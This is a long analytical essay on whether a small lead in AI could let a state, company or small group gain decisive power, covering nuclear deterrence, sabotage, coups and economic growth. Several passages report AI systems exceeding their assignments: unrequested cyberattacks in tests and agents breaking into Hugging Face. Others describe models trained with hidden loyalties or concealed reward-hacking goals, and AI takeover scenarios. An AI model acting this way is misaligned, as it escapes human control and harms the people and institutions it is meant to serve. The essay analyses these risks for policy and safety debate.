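American leaders also did not know how soon their nuclear monopoly would end. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A leader that expects to stay ahead for four more years has little reason to take a terrible risk now. The Soviet Union already had the bomb by the time the United States had built several hundred.

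The monopoly is consistent with Kokotajlo's conjecture about how long a lead must be. The United States was four years ahead in only one weapon, but his formula would have required a lead of about 30 years, because technology in general was not advancing ten or 100 times faster than in the industrial era.

But the episode shows that much of a lead can pass before an invention becomes a usable force. An AI company would avoid part of this delay, because it can copy a finished program onto thousands of computers within hours. But if the program designs a new kind of drone, somebody still has to build it. Restraint may also be less reliable if the leader is an AI acting for itself, since it would not have to worry about voters and might not share their moral objections.

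### What a disarming strike would require

A country with nuclear weapons can now deter a much stronger one by threatening to retaliate. This depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything Russia considers vital. The outcome of such a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war.

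In the same interview with Rodriguez, former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once. It could disable the communications that leaders use to order a launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles the rival had left.

Destroying all the weapons is especially hard because some of them are on submarines. The ocean covers more than 100 million square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided before either crew detected the other. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine would still face a catastrophe.

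The table shows how demanding this is. It gives the chance that an attacker destroys every target, assuming that the chance is the same for each target and that success against one does not affect the chances against the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
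| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |

In reality, the chances would be correlated, because a new way of detecting submarines might reveal all of them and a single software error might hide several. The attacker would struggle to find out which was true. It could test its sensors on its own submarines and practise parts of the operation, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against the real target. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this firmly enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads.

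### Where AI might weaken deterrence

AI seems most likely to help find road-mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search this material much faster and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to watch or bomb. It might also combine data from thousands of underwater sensors to track submarines, but Winter-Levy expects the physics of the ocean to limit how well this works.

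The defender can respond with cheap measures, such as covering roads with netting, building decoys, driving its launchers faster or playing recordings of submarines underwater. These do not require AI as good as the attacker's. If the defender adds 900 convincing decoys to 100 launchers, the attacker has ten times as many targets to check.

Cyberattacks may be a more plausible way to prevent retaliation. A leadership bunker 700 metres underground may survive any bomb, but its occupants still need a network to send their orders. Cutting the network might not be enough, though, because some commanders already have instructions. Each of the four British submarines that carry nuclear missiles has a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. An attack on the network might also alarm the rival into launching while it still could.

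Software matters for modest leads because a developer can use it as a source of force without waiting for factories. AI is also quickly getting better at attacking computer systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The Next Web reported in September 2026 on British government tests of a version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

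AI agents have also carried out at least one serious attack outside a simulation. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. This is good evidence that AI can attack well-run companies. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear command networks, which governments keep separate from ordinary systems and back up with other ways of sending orders. An attacker would also need to disrupt every site at once and keep them all disrupted until its missiles arrived.

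The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. Winter-Levy thinks a rapid advance could leave a rival temporarily vulnerable, especially if the advance is in analysing intelligence that a country already collects, because nobody else would see it happen. Rivals would have much more warning if the leader were filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile shield. But even a government that received a perfect plan overnight would have to test equipment, train people and change its procedures before carrying it out, and these delays could use up a lead of a few months.

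Nuclear deterrence protects countries better than it protects their political systems. The nine states with nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate against a foreign attacker that has cities of its own to lose, but they cannot use this threat against a faction in their own capital or an AI whose copies are running in data centres all over the world.

### Sabotage by rivals

A country that feared losing its deterrent could act before the leader was ready to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to dominating the world. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

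"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe ways a state could respond to a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building. According to the paper, major powers can already do much of this, so a government should expect its rivals to respond if it openly pursues superintelligence. To make the standoff more stable, the paper suggests building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and allowing inspections.

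Sabotage would be especially effective against a modest lead. If the leader is three months ahead and an attack stops its work for three months, the follower catches up, however fast progress is. But the follower would have to notice the danger in time. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold and the follower takes two months to confirm this, the leader will by then have made 20 months of progress at the old rate.

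Three RAND Corporation researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One difficulty is that the rival would have to attack first, perhaps on the basis of uncertain intelligence, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a threat of retaliation that a country hopes never to carry out. The leader might also have nuclear weapons. The rival would therefore have to fear the leader's AI more than it feared a war.

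It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about a project that lets AI take over AI research and rapidly improve itself. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that rivals would need to act on earlier, more visible signs. Even these signs may be hard to agree on. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter within months, and no point in that rise was an obvious trigger for an attack.

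Past attempts at sabotage have mostly just delayed their targets. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret weapons programme. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer could likewise spread its work over many sites, keep copies of its models and resume training after an attack. But a large data centre is hard to hide, and replacing damaged electrical equipment might take months.

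The leader could use sabotage too. If its AI is better at attacking and defending computers, it may be able to protect its own research while slowing the follower's. Sabotage, which was supposed to keep the lead small, might then increase it.

### Seizing a state from within

A group that already has some authority inside a state might be able to take power without facing foreign armies or nuclear deterrence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

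Coups usually depend on many people who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit of the security service refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that did the work of soldiers and officials would not refuse unless someone had designed them to.

The simplest danger is that a head of state replaces people with AI systems that obey only the head of state. This could happen without any hidden flaw in the systems. A law might even require them to follow the head of state's orders, without saying what they should do if those orders are illegal.

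AI systems might also have secret loyalties. A company executive, or an AI that already controlled the company, could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help its real master. The model might pass this loyalty on by helping to train its successors. If an army used such a model to control drones, it would unknowingly give the model's real master control of part of its forces.

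A few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan strategy, develop weapons, find weaknesses in computer systems and influence officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways the group could use these advantages to take control of a state. It could stage a military coup, build its own armed forces, or gradually remove the legal limits on a leader already in office.

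Exclusive access makes a modest lead much more dangerous than it appears when companies are compared only with each other. To seize a state from within, the group has to be ahead of the courts, police, journalists and legislators who might stop it, but not far ahead of the next AI developer. Most of those who might stop it can use only the AI that is on sale, so two companies could be level with each other while both were a year ahead of their own government.

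Safety measures can also create exclusive access. OpenAI has limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers because criminals might misuse them. That is a good reason, but the restriction leaves very few people with full access to one of the most powerful AI models available. As models become more dangerous, a company may have stronger reasons to restrict them, and the people with full access will have a larger advantage over everyone else.

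### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers:

- train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks;
- keep records of how staff use the most capable systems;
- have independent experts check models for secret loyalties;
- share powerful capabilities with several groups that can watch one another.

They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy systems for important functions from several independent suppliers.

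Using several suppliers is probably the easiest of these safeguards to judge. If one company supplies the software for all of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in that software could turn all of them. With three equal suppliers, it could turn only a third, and the rest might be able to resist. This protection fails if all three suppliers built their software on the same underlying model, or if the drones that change sides are the ones guarding the capital.

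Checking for secret loyalties is less reliable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that goal. They then asked four teams to find the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A government looking for a carefully concealed loyalty would therefore need deep access to a company's models, and even that might not be enough.

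Sharing powerful models also carries risks, because each additional organisation with access could misuse them or have them stolen by spies. It would help to give a court or a parliamentary committee AI as capable as the president's, but not to give it to every political party's private militia. The safeguard depends on choosing recipients who have reasons to stop one another.

These measures also have to be in place early. Once the group has much better AI than its overseers, the overseers may no longer understand what they are checking. A leader who controls the army can also cancel the inspections.

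### Whether a company could do what a state can

Christiano granted that a major power might win a war through a lead in technology, but not that a company might. Kokotajlo answered in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company could take over its government first.

An AI project that captured a government would skip most of the growth it needed to match the output of the whole world. A project that spends $1 billion a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have to double in size almost 17 times. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would have to double only twice. By taking over the American government, the project would skip about 15 doublings and also gain an army and the power to tax.

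A company has captured a large state before. In 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 soldiers of Britain's East India Company against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, had secretly agreed with Clive to hold back his troops. The company won and made Mir Jafar the new ruler. By 1765, it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for further conquests.

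The East India Company's takeover of Bengal is a closer precedent for Kokotajlo's scenario than Cortés, because a private company used a rich state's internal divisions to take it over, despite having a much smaller army. But the company did have soldiers, and its headquarters were in London, where the ruler of Bengal could not reach them. It never gained the same control over Britain. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 and took over its government of India in 1858, although many of its members had made money from the company.

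An American AI company is in a weaker position against its own government. The government can seize its offices, staff and many of its data centres, and the company has no army. A lead in AI does not change this immediately, because police can still arrest an executive and turn off a building's electricity. But if the government's police, army and intelligence services come to depend on the company's AI, the government might need the company's cooperation to act against it.

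## Selling the technology or keeping it

A project that is ahead in AI has to pay for its research until it can use its lead. It can sell its technology, which may help rivals catch up, or withhold it and live on money from investors, a parent company or a government. Christiano and Kokotajlo argued about this choice in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post.

Christiano thought that a project that withheld its technology would fall behind. Companies let others use their inventions because the payments help them invent more. A project that refuses earns less than its rivals, so it can buy less of what it needs, including chips. He also thought secrecy would be unnecessary, because a project whose technology made it far more productive than everybody else could take over the world just by selling products.

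Kokotajlo agreed that withholding the technology loses in the long run, but he thought a project could survive on outside money for several years. His example was DeepMind, which he estimated was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He also doubted that any company could take over the world by selling things, because eventually a government would tax or nationalise it, or competitors would copy it. Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of American oil, but the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911.

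### How long the money lasts

Christiano's argument is stronger when the economy is growing quickly. As Kokotajlo came to understand it, the backers who can afford the leading project one year may, three years later, be far poorer than companies that have been selling AI throughout the boom.

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on research in the first year. The first sells its AI and pays for research out of its revenue, which grows as fast as the economy. The second sells nothing and has raised $40 billion. It has to match the seller's spending to keep its lead.

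| | Economy grows 3 per cent a year | Economy doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's spending, year 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Seller's spending, year 2 | $10.3 billion | $20 billion |
| Seller's spending, year 3 | $10.6 billion | $40 billion |
| Cost of matching it for three years | $30.9 billion | $70 billion |
| What happens to the $40 billion | $9.1 billion left after three years | Runs out three months into year 3 |

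If the withholder in the fast economy spread its money evenly over the three years instead, the seller would outspend it three to one in the last year.

The table assumes that the withholder leaves its unspent money in the bank. If it bought shares that rose as fast as the economy, the $40 billion would last four years in both cases. Its backers become poor only if their wealth is in assets that don't gain value in the boom, and a parent company that owns data centres would probably do very well.

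The withholder may not need three years either. If Davidson is right that AI would go from human level to far beyond it within a year, a company could sell its models until they reached human level and then stop. With $40 billion in reserve, it could match the seller for 12 months, even in the third year of the fast economy. This seems the most practical version of Kokotajlo's plan, although rivals might take the sudden withdrawal as a warning.

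Kokotajlo also suggested that AI might speed up AI research well before it sped up the economy, so no boom would make the backers poor. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, thought this possible if progress depended more on ideas than on computing power and the leading projects were willing to give up short-term profits. He was unsure about the first and thought the second was false.

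### Selling a service without the method

Wei Dai proposed a middle course, in which a company sells the use of its AI but keeps secret how it works. If AI research was making the economy grow that fast, he expected at least a tenth of world output to go into it. That would now be at least $10 trillion a year, more than 20 times the revenue of Google's parent company, so even Google would need to earn money from its AI. Google already lets everybody use its search engine while keeping the ranking method secret. An AI company could also try to stop its customers from using the service for AI research. Kokotajlo liked this idea because it removed much of the conflict between profit and secrecy.

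The protection depends on how much a customer can learn from using the product. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that selling access to a model exposes it to distillation. Even advertising can reveal useful information. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Forethought thinks this made it much easier to build similar systems.

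A ban on AI research would also be hard to enforce, because much of that research is ordinary programming. The company might do better to sell an older model and keep its best one for internal use. This works well if it is so far ahead that its second-best model still beats everything else on the market. If it is only a few months ahead, customers may go to a rival that sells its best model.

### Paying for secrecy with taxes

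A government could fund a secret project without selling anything. Kokotajlo imagined an economy that grows quickly because of AI technology that everybody can use. The government taxes this economy to fund an AGI project that uses all the public ideas but publishes none of its own.

This solves the withholder's problem in the example above. A tax of about 0.03 per cent would raise $10 billion from a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. If the economy doubles every year, the same tax rate raises $20 billion in the second year and $40 billion in the third, the same amounts the seller spends. A tax of 1 per cent would raise $300 billion in the first year.

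Other governments could do the same, so the project's rivals would be foreign states as well as companies. The country's own AI companies might also grow much faster than the economy as a whole, and the government would then have to keep raising the tax to match them. Still, taxation seems a much more reliable way to pay for secrecy than private investment, because the government does not have to persuade anyone that the project will make a profit.

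### When a lead compounds

Besides keeping a project going, sales might increase its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models competition between a leading and a following economy, each of which may be a country or a group of countries. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

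The model tracks how good each side's AI is, how widely each side uses it, and how much computing hardware each side has. Along with other capital, these determine income. A lead can widen in three ways:

- Better AI speeds up the development of AI.
- Wider use of AI provides data and experience that improve it, and the improvements lead to wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, better AI and more income.

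A project that withholds its technology can benefit from the first of these. The other two need customers, or at least very large-scale use, so they favour Christiano's seller.

Copying and imitation pull the other way. To see when the lead wins out, consider the feedback between use and quality while there is plenty of hardware. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. Once the initial head start is over, the model reduces to

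d*x*/d*t* = −*rx* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *sz*

Here *r* and *s* are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and *ρ* is how strongly better AI increases its use. If *r* and *s* are positive, the lead compounds when *βρ* is greater than *rs*.

For example, suppose the gap in quality closes at 15 per cent a year and the gap in use at 20 per cent, so *rs* is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the lead grows, but so slowly that it would take about 26 years to go from 20 per cent to 44 per cent.

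If hardware is scarce, the lead depends on how much of its extra income the leader spends on more hardware. Let *μ* be the strength of this reinvestment and *q* the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. When other investment adjusts quickly, the lead compounds if *βμ* is greater than *r*(*q* − *μ*). With *r* at 0.15 and *q* at 0.2, a *μ* of 0.05 requires *β* to be above 0.45. Doubling *μ* to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.15. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect a leader rich enough to keep buying chips.

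Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead tended to fade in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew values for the effect of better AI on its own development evenly from −0.3, where copying closes the gap quickly, to 0.5, where the gap widens by itself. Over 60 per cent of the runs therefore assumed that the gap widens by itself. Nearly 80 per cent of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The upper limit of 0.5 rests partly on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software survives copying.

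In this model, selling and reinvesting seldom produce an enormous lead unless AI is also improving itself. Building such a lead also takes a long time. Sytsma's plain-language summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it.

The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. When investment adjusted quickly, 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a modest lead might be enough, but only if the feedback is already strong. Sytsma had no data on how strongly AI improves through use or how strongly better AI increases its use, and let both vary from 0 to 1.

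The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any kind of work and stays under human control. It leaves out alliances and armies, though a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons. The forces that close the gap in the model do not get stronger as it widens, even though a country far behind usually has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect could limit the gap to a very large but finite size.

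### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought asks whether one country could dominate the world through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at 3 per cent a year, their relative sizes never change. But if AI can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more AI workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size, so that the larger economy pulls further ahead.

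Suppose one economy has 60 per cent of world output and the other has 40 per cent, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger starts out growing at 5 per cent a year and the smaller at 3.3 per cent. After 18 years, the larger is ten times its original size and the smaller two and a half times, so the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. Less than two years later, its share passes 98 per cent. The formula would make its output infinite after 20 years, so some physical limit would have to stop this growth before then.

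The example treats the two economies as separate. If the smaller countries trade with one another, the leader has to be compared with their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with, which may be possible. By Forethought's figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to almost three-quarters.

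No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds machines that chip factories cannot easily replace. But a leader with more than half of world output might accept a temporary loss to become independent. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader's share stays the same. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually.

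Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle, and it makes the choice between selling and withholding a problem for a whole country. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. Their AI might tell German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies were selling, the German companies might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

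Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The most likely case is that a group of allies, such as the United States and its partners, restricts sales to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the leading country might also make the effort.

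A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought secrecy would become much easier once AIs did all the research, since no people would know the secrets. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is a good point about research, but it does not cover products, because a foreign buyer can still take a robot apart to see how it works.

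A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader had 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, others could later copy its technology and still not catch up.

Forethought also considers a single company, which would first have to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by using a short lead to buy most of the world's chips. It would then have to acquire more factories and machines than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of them. If the company started with $1 trillion of them and that stock doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought has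 since come to think fast doubling is more likely if AI has already improved itself far beyond human level. Even then, the company would have to keep governments from intervening.

### Coalitions of followers

The followers could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard because the leader could benefit from their research without sharing its own. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten followers each have 20 secret ones, with no overlap. If the followers pool their secrets, they have 1,200 ideas and the leader has 1,100. But if the pooled ideas leak to the leader, it has 1,300 and is ahead again.

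He expected such a pool to leak, since a large part of the world contains many people who might share or sell what they know. To keep the leader out, the coalition would need either strict secrecy, which would put a few executives in charge, or a universal embargo. A coalition powerful enough to enforce an embargo could instead take over the leading project or shut it down.

Christiano saw no reason for a coalition to look very different from the world economy. Companies already keep some technology private and charge others to use it. The leader could buy what it needed like everyone else, but it would have to sell something to pay for it. If it refused to sell, the others would grow faster without any special agreement. He also doubted that the advantage in spying would make up for the income lost by not trading.

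Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo emphasised a few exceptional researchers who talk face to face, while Christiano emphasised computing power, energy and data. The leader can get much of what it needs from publications and leaks if Kokotajlo is right, but not if Christiano is, because leaked papers do not provide computing power. Kokotajlo replied that one project might then pull ahead by having the most computing power. Christiano answered that to have more than all the others together, a project would already need a large share of the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states.

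The economy may change before a coalition forms. Another commenter imagined that AI companies' revenue grew 50-fold while other companies' revenue only doubled. If AI companies began with 1 per cent of all revenue, they would end with about a fifth. A few board members might then have more power than most governments do now.

Trading blocs may also be unstable. In Forethought's example, 51 out of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could form a smaller bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology or a binding agreement could hold the bloc together, and that the risk is lower for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

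Kokotajlo noted that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually join together to defeat the most powerful one, but rarely try. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. These coalitions would prevent one project from dominating only if none fell far behind, and a coalition of companies may make decisions more slowly than a single company.

Denying the leader hardware may be more practical than sharing secrets. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restrict the leader's computing power and slow its progress, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Weaker measures that started earlier often worked better than strong ones.

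American controls on chip exports are a real example of such denial, although here the leader is using it against a follower. DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls by being more efficient. An embargo also leaves its target with the chips it already has, so it would do little to stop a leader that needed only a few more months.

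## Whether an efficient market would rule the advantage out

Coalitions and embargoes need somebody to organise them, but Christiano thought ordinary investors might keep a small project from dominating the world just by seeking profit. If a small project could build AI powerful enough to take over, slightly weaker AI should already have made other people rich, and they would be the project's competitors.

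### Christiano's argument

Suppose a project can raise $X and use it to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that somebody could have raised $X/2 six months earlier and trained an AI that would merely have transformed the world. This would almost certainly have been worth doing, because it would have earned "6 months of absurd profits". By the time the project spent its $X, it would face rivals with AI nearly as good as its own.

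The argument is strongest when $X is small. If $X is $1 billion, the earlier investor spends $500 million and makes a profit if the weaker AI earns more than that in six months. Google's parent company takes in more than $500 million a day, so this is a low bar for a technology that transforms the world.

Investors need a larger payoff if they doubt that the plan will work. An investor who gives it a 10 per cent chance needs to expect $5 billion from success, and one who gives it a 1 per cent chance needs to expect $50 billion. A plan that many people know about can therefore stay unfunded because few of them believe in it. A large investor could still spread money over many such long shots.

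Christiano made the same argument about force. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody could already have built a less expensive AI that gave a large military advantage and used it to seize the project's resources.

He allowed that success could be sudden. In the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he said he would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. He would find it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and took in $100 billion a year, and crazier still if somebody spent $100 million and took over the world. He thought that how surprising a jump is depends on how much a worse version would have been worth earlier and how hard it is to raise money on that scale.

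Christiano first used the phrase "a really gigantic market failure" in 2019, in reply to Kokotajlo's suggestion that one project might pull ahead by having the most computing power, even if that was only a tiny share of the world's total. Christiano argued that if size brought such large benefits, somebody should already have paid for a much bigger project. He did not rule out that everybody had missed the opportunity, but he wanted an explanation of why.

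Kokotajlo answered that he was not sure whether he was assuming a market failure, and asked whether Christiano meant that an efficient market would put a large share of its money into a single AI project. This possibility is a problem for the idea that markets keep projects level. If a project twice as large is much more than twice as good, investors who want the best return should back one project and abandon the rest, so efficient investment would create a leader. But that leader would already be a large part of the world economy, not the small project that Christiano's argument was about.

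### Secrets and neglected paths

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was describing a world without secrets. He took the word "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could find out but few have. In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument requires many powerful groups to know which path leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be. They must also be able to act on this knowledge and have done so as early as they could. Otherwise, somebody could spend $1 billion on the right path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it.

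Yudkowsky has written fiction about a world that works as Christiano's argument requires. When a new virus appears there, vaccine factories already exist, because investors calculated long ago how much a fast vaccine would be worth. Nobody had built such factories on Earth when Covid-19 arrived. They would have been worth much more to humanity than they cost, but private investors may have been right not to build them, since governments would probably have stopped them from charging anything close to what a fast vaccine was worth.

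His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about cases like this, in which an improvement is known and affordable but nobody who could make it would benefit enough. He also points out that a price can stay wrong when people cannot bet against it. Someone who thinks a city's houses are overpriced can refuse to buy one, but this does little to bring the price down.

Yudkowsky's historical examples were the Wright brothers, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. People were spending heavily on transport, weapons and software at the time, but hardly anybody was working on those particular inventions. He said investment in each area "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

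Christiano estimated that the 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program was about ten years ahead of the trend, even after correcting for faster hardware and for the way DeepMind measured the program's strength. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and the 2017 version was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five.

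He did not think this counted against his view. Few people had tried hard to build a Go program, so a large and well-equipped team could make progress quickly. Winning at Go also earns very little, so nobody had passed up a large profit. He expected far more money to go into any AI that came close to dominating the world.

The atomic bomb is a better example for Yudkowsky, because governments badly wanted to win the war. Christiano called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. Even so, the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of today's dollars. By his rough figures, the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions, and the project used only a couple of per cent of munitions spending. The bomb therefore shows that a small part of a large budget can produce a sudden advantage, but not that a small organisation can, since the United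 States was already outspending every other country.

A more recent case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 after spending roughly 100 times as much on it as on GPT-2, by Christiano's estimate. Researchers already knew that larger models did better, though many expected the gains to run out. In the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, Matthew Barnett estimated from a standard test of text prediction that GPT-3 arrived one or two years earlier than expected from ordinary progress. He suggested that OpenAI had seen an opportunity to use far more computing power than anybody else. Gwern, a writer on AI, replied that the result had shocked nearly everybody who had dismissed scaling.

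Christiano counted laboratories' failure to invest in scaling as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he thought there was more evidence against it. GPT-3 seems to show that a company can gain a year or two by investing in an idea that its rivals know about but neglect. It also shows that the resulting advantage can be small, since GPT-3 earned modest sums at first and several competitors later built models at least as good.

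Another reader of the 2021 discussions noticed that the argument is hard to test against history. Someone who decides how broadly to define a field only after a success can make that success fit either view. When a start-up succeeds spectacularly, one can always say that few people were working on its particular problem. For example, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, but many were working on flight, counting balloons and airships.

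A fair test requires judging beforehand whether powerful AI is more likely to come from an approach that many companies are pursuing or from one that most have neglected. Christiano expected it to come from a popular approach. Yudkowsky thought a neglected one more likely but granted that dozens of companies might already be pursuing the approach that succeeds. Since 2021, companies have put most of their money into large language models, which have also produced most of the progress. This makes a surprise from a neglected approach less likely than it looked then, although one new training method can still put a company ahead for a while.

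### The five assumptions behind it

The market can stop a small project only if five things are true. The table shows what would make each of them false, and whether that would contradict the efficient market hypothesis.

| Assumption | What could make it false | Does this contradict the efficient market hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly weaker AI is worth nearly as much | A threshold in the technology | No |
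| Its owner can legally earn that value | Permits, bans or price controls | No |
| Investors know about the opportunity | Secrecy | Only the strong form, and only if the share price leaves out the secret's value |
| | Investors misjudge public evidence | The semi-strong and strong forms, if share prices are wrong as a result |
| Money buys capability before the lead runs out | The time it takes to build data centres and hire staff | No |
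| Shareholders receive the gains from a takeover | Whoever takes over keeps them, or nobody survives to enjoy them | No |

Most of these failures leave prices accurate, but they can still prevent investors from funding a rival, for reasons of technology, law, construction or secrecy.

#### What a weaker AI is worth

Davidson's model of takeoff allows a rough estimate of how good the $X/2 system would be. If a dollar buys twice as much effective compute every six months, half the money spent six months earlier buys a quarter of the effective compute. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If each tenfold increase within that range adds the same share of tasks, a system with a quarter of the effective compute needed for all the tasks can do about 88 per cent of them.

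If people did the remaining 12 per cent of the tasks and nothing else held them up, each could produce about eight times as much as before. The profits would be absurd, as Christiano said. If the gap is tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, the weaker system can do only about 52 per cent of the tasks, and each person produces about twice as much as before, which would still be worth a great deal of money.

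So the weaker AI is worth little only if its abilities depend on some threshold that it has not crossed. Yudkowsky expects such a threshold. He also doubted that having nearly all of a successful company's ideas usually brings a proportionate reward, and asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 per cent of Amazon's market value. This example counts less against Christiano's view than it seems to, because online shoppers can leave a slightly worse shop for a better one. The worse shop might have been very valuable if Amazon had started six months later.

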